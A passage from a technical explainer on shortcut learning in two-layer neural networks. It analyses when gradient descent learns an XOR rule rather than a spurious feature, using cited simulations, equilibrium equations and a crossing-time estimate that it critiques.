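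The state of the gates also means that retraining the output layer could not produce the correct rule, even on data in which the shortcut is useless. Neurons with positive output weights are active only when x₃ = 1, and the others only when x₃ = −1. For a given value of x₃, every active neuron is thus a linear function of x₁ and x₂, apart from noise. Any new output weights would combine these into another linear function of x₁ and x₂, which cannot represent XOR.

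### When the shortcut fails on a constant share of examples

If λ stays fixed as d grows, the theorem no longer covers the later phase. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this case with 10 neurons, 100 dimensions, starting size 0.01, step size 0.05 and batches of 5,000 examples. At small λ, the shortcut stayed dominant. At larger λ, several neurons began to learn the XOR rule around step 500.

The neurons split into those with large XOR weights and small shortcut weights, and those with the reverse. There were more XOR neurons when λ was larger. In runs with 50 neurons, the average margin on the minority group was strongly negative for small λ, but for larger λ the network eventually classified both the majority and minority groups perfectly, although it still had shortcut neurons.

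Qiu and colleagues had seen the same split in networks of 100 neurons trained on more complicated Boolean rules. They also found that the networks eventually learned the correct rule perfectly when the shortcut agreed with it on 99% of examples. The split would explain why retraining only the output layer on balanced data often helps, since it can reduce the weights of the shortcut neurons and leave the others in place. This can work only after some neurons have learned the correct rule.

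#### Why the shortcut weights shrink and then remain

In the simulations, the shortcut weights first grew exponentially and then fell. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that w₃ overshoots its equilibrium and then shrinks, which weakens the suppression of XOR. Their equation makes this unlikely for small steps, because a single quantity whose rate of change is a smooth function of its current value cannot overshoot an equilibrium. By one of their lemmas, w₃ also converges monotonically if there is no XOR weight.

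The XOR neurons themselves could account for the fall. Suppose they add a margin of r to every example, and the shortcut neurons add s on majority examples and subtract s on minority examples. The pushes on s balance when

(1 − λ)/(1 + e^(r + s)) = λ/(1 + e^(r − s))

With λ = 0.1, the solution falls from s = 2.2 at r = 0 to about 1.3 at r = 2. As r grows without bound, s approaches ½·ln((1 − λ)/λ), or 1.1. The shortcut's contribution therefore halves but doesn't vanish, although its share of the total output tends to zero. (Qiu and colleagues use this two-part description and write that s goes to zero in the limit, but their loss function gives half the original value.)

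This calculation explains why the shortcut persists after the network has learned XOR, but not how a network starts learning XOR when its gates already follow x₃.

### An idealized estimate for one neuron

LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a simplified calculation of when XOR overtakes the shortcut. It follows a single neuron with |a| = |w₃|, in the limit of small steps, and measures time as τ = η × steps. The XOR weight grows according to

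du/dτ = w₃² · [ (1 − λ)·(1 − ψ(q₁)) + λ·(1 − ψ(q₂)) ] · u

where q₁ and q₂ are the neuron's output margins on majority and minority examples. The calculation starts with the shortcut at its equilibrium, so w₃² = ln((1 − λ)/λ), and ignores the effect of u on the two margins. The bracket is then 2λ(1 − λ), and u grows exponentially at the constant rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The XOR weight reaches the size of the shortcut weight at

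τ* = ln( w₃/u₀ ) / R

where u₀ is the XOR weight at the start. A value of 0.001 is typical for the simulations above, because θ/√d is 0.01/10. For λ = 0.1, w₃ is √2.20 = 1.48 and R is 0.18 × 2.20 = 0.396. The crossing time is ln(1,480)/0.396 = 18.5, or about 370 steps of size 0.05. The table compares this with other values of λ.

| Shortcut error rate λ | Shortcut weight | XOR growth rate R | Steps until XOR overtakes |
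|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.195 | 660 |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.396 | 370 |
| 0.01 | 2.14 | 0.091 | 1,690 |
| 0.001 | 2.63 | 0.014 | 11,400 |

The shortcut also takes time to reach its equilibrium, roughly 250 steps at λ = 0.1 and 220 at λ = 0.01, which brings the totals to about 620 and 1,900 steps. In the simulations with large enough λ, neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, which is the same order of magnitude. However, this agreement only weakly supports the estimate, because the average gradients imply that XOR alone would take just under 400 steps in the same setting.

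The estimate's numbers are rough, but a more serious problem is that its growth equation for u treats an upper bound in the proof as an exact equality. For a neuron whose gate follows x₃, the actual push on u is close to zero, because the neuron is active on both opposite XOR inputs and their contributions cancel. A single neuron would therefore not switch from the shortcut to XOR as the calculation describes, and in the simulations the two rules ended up in separate neurons.

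Another artefact appears in the row for λ = 0.4, where the estimated crossing takes longer than at λ = 0.1 even though a weaker shortcut should make XOR easier to learn. The model ties the output weight to the shortcut weight, so a weak shortcut leaves the neuron with a small output weight, which slows XOR learning. R is largest at λ ≈ 0.18, and the estimate is misleading well above that.

The network could more plausibly learn the XOR rule through a separate small neuron. At the shortcut's equilibrium, the average push on w₃ is zero for every neuron, so a neuron that is still small would not turn into a shortcut neuron. Its XOR weight would grow as it does without a shortcut, but at 4λ(1 − λ) times the speed, the factor Qiu and colleagues derived. This factor is 0.36 for λ = 0.1 and 0.04 for λ = 0.01. Starting from the same XOR weight of 0.001, the neuron would need about 1,100 steps in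 the first case and 10,000 in the second to catch up with the shortcut neurons.

These figures are also rough, and they assume that such neurons exist. In the theorem's setting, all neurons start with the same length and develop large shortcut weights at about the same time, so there may be no such neurons. With more varied starting weights, some neurons could lag behind. There is still no proof for many neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar expect that one is possible for infinitely wide networks but would require new techniques.

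### A shortcut that is never wrong

When λ is constant, the minority examples keep pushing the network towards XOR. A network that uses only x₃ can't bring the ordinary logistic loss below 0.325 at λ = 0.1, or below 0.056 at λ = 0.01. Each minority example contributes a larger gradient than each majority example because the network classifies it confidently and wrongly. A neuron that begins to respond to XOR reduces these errors.

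Online training also matters. In the noisy LMS-7 experiment, the networks could memorize the exceptions to the linear cue because they saw the same training set repeatedly. When every batch contains new examples, a network can reduce the remaining loss only by learning a rule that also works on new inputs.

If x₃ always equals the label, there are no minority examples and the pressure disappears. The shortcut has no equilibrium, so Q keeps growing and the gradient on every example shrinks towards zero. The idealized crossing times fit this trend, since reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the crossing take almost seven times as long. The theorem sets no positive lower limit on λ, so it includes cases in which the shortcut fails so rarely that a whole training run probably contains no minority examples.

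The rule that gives the larger normalized margin also depends on whether the data include minority examples, where x₃ is wrong. If x₃ is always right, a bias-free network that uses only x₃ can reach a normalized margin of 0.25, while one that uses only XOR reaches at most 0.177. Adding XOR to x₃ doesn't raise the margin above 0.25, at least for networks that put no weight on the noise coordinates. If the data include even a few minority examples, the network that uses only x₃ has a negative margin, while the XOR network still has 0.177, so a positive margin requires XOR.
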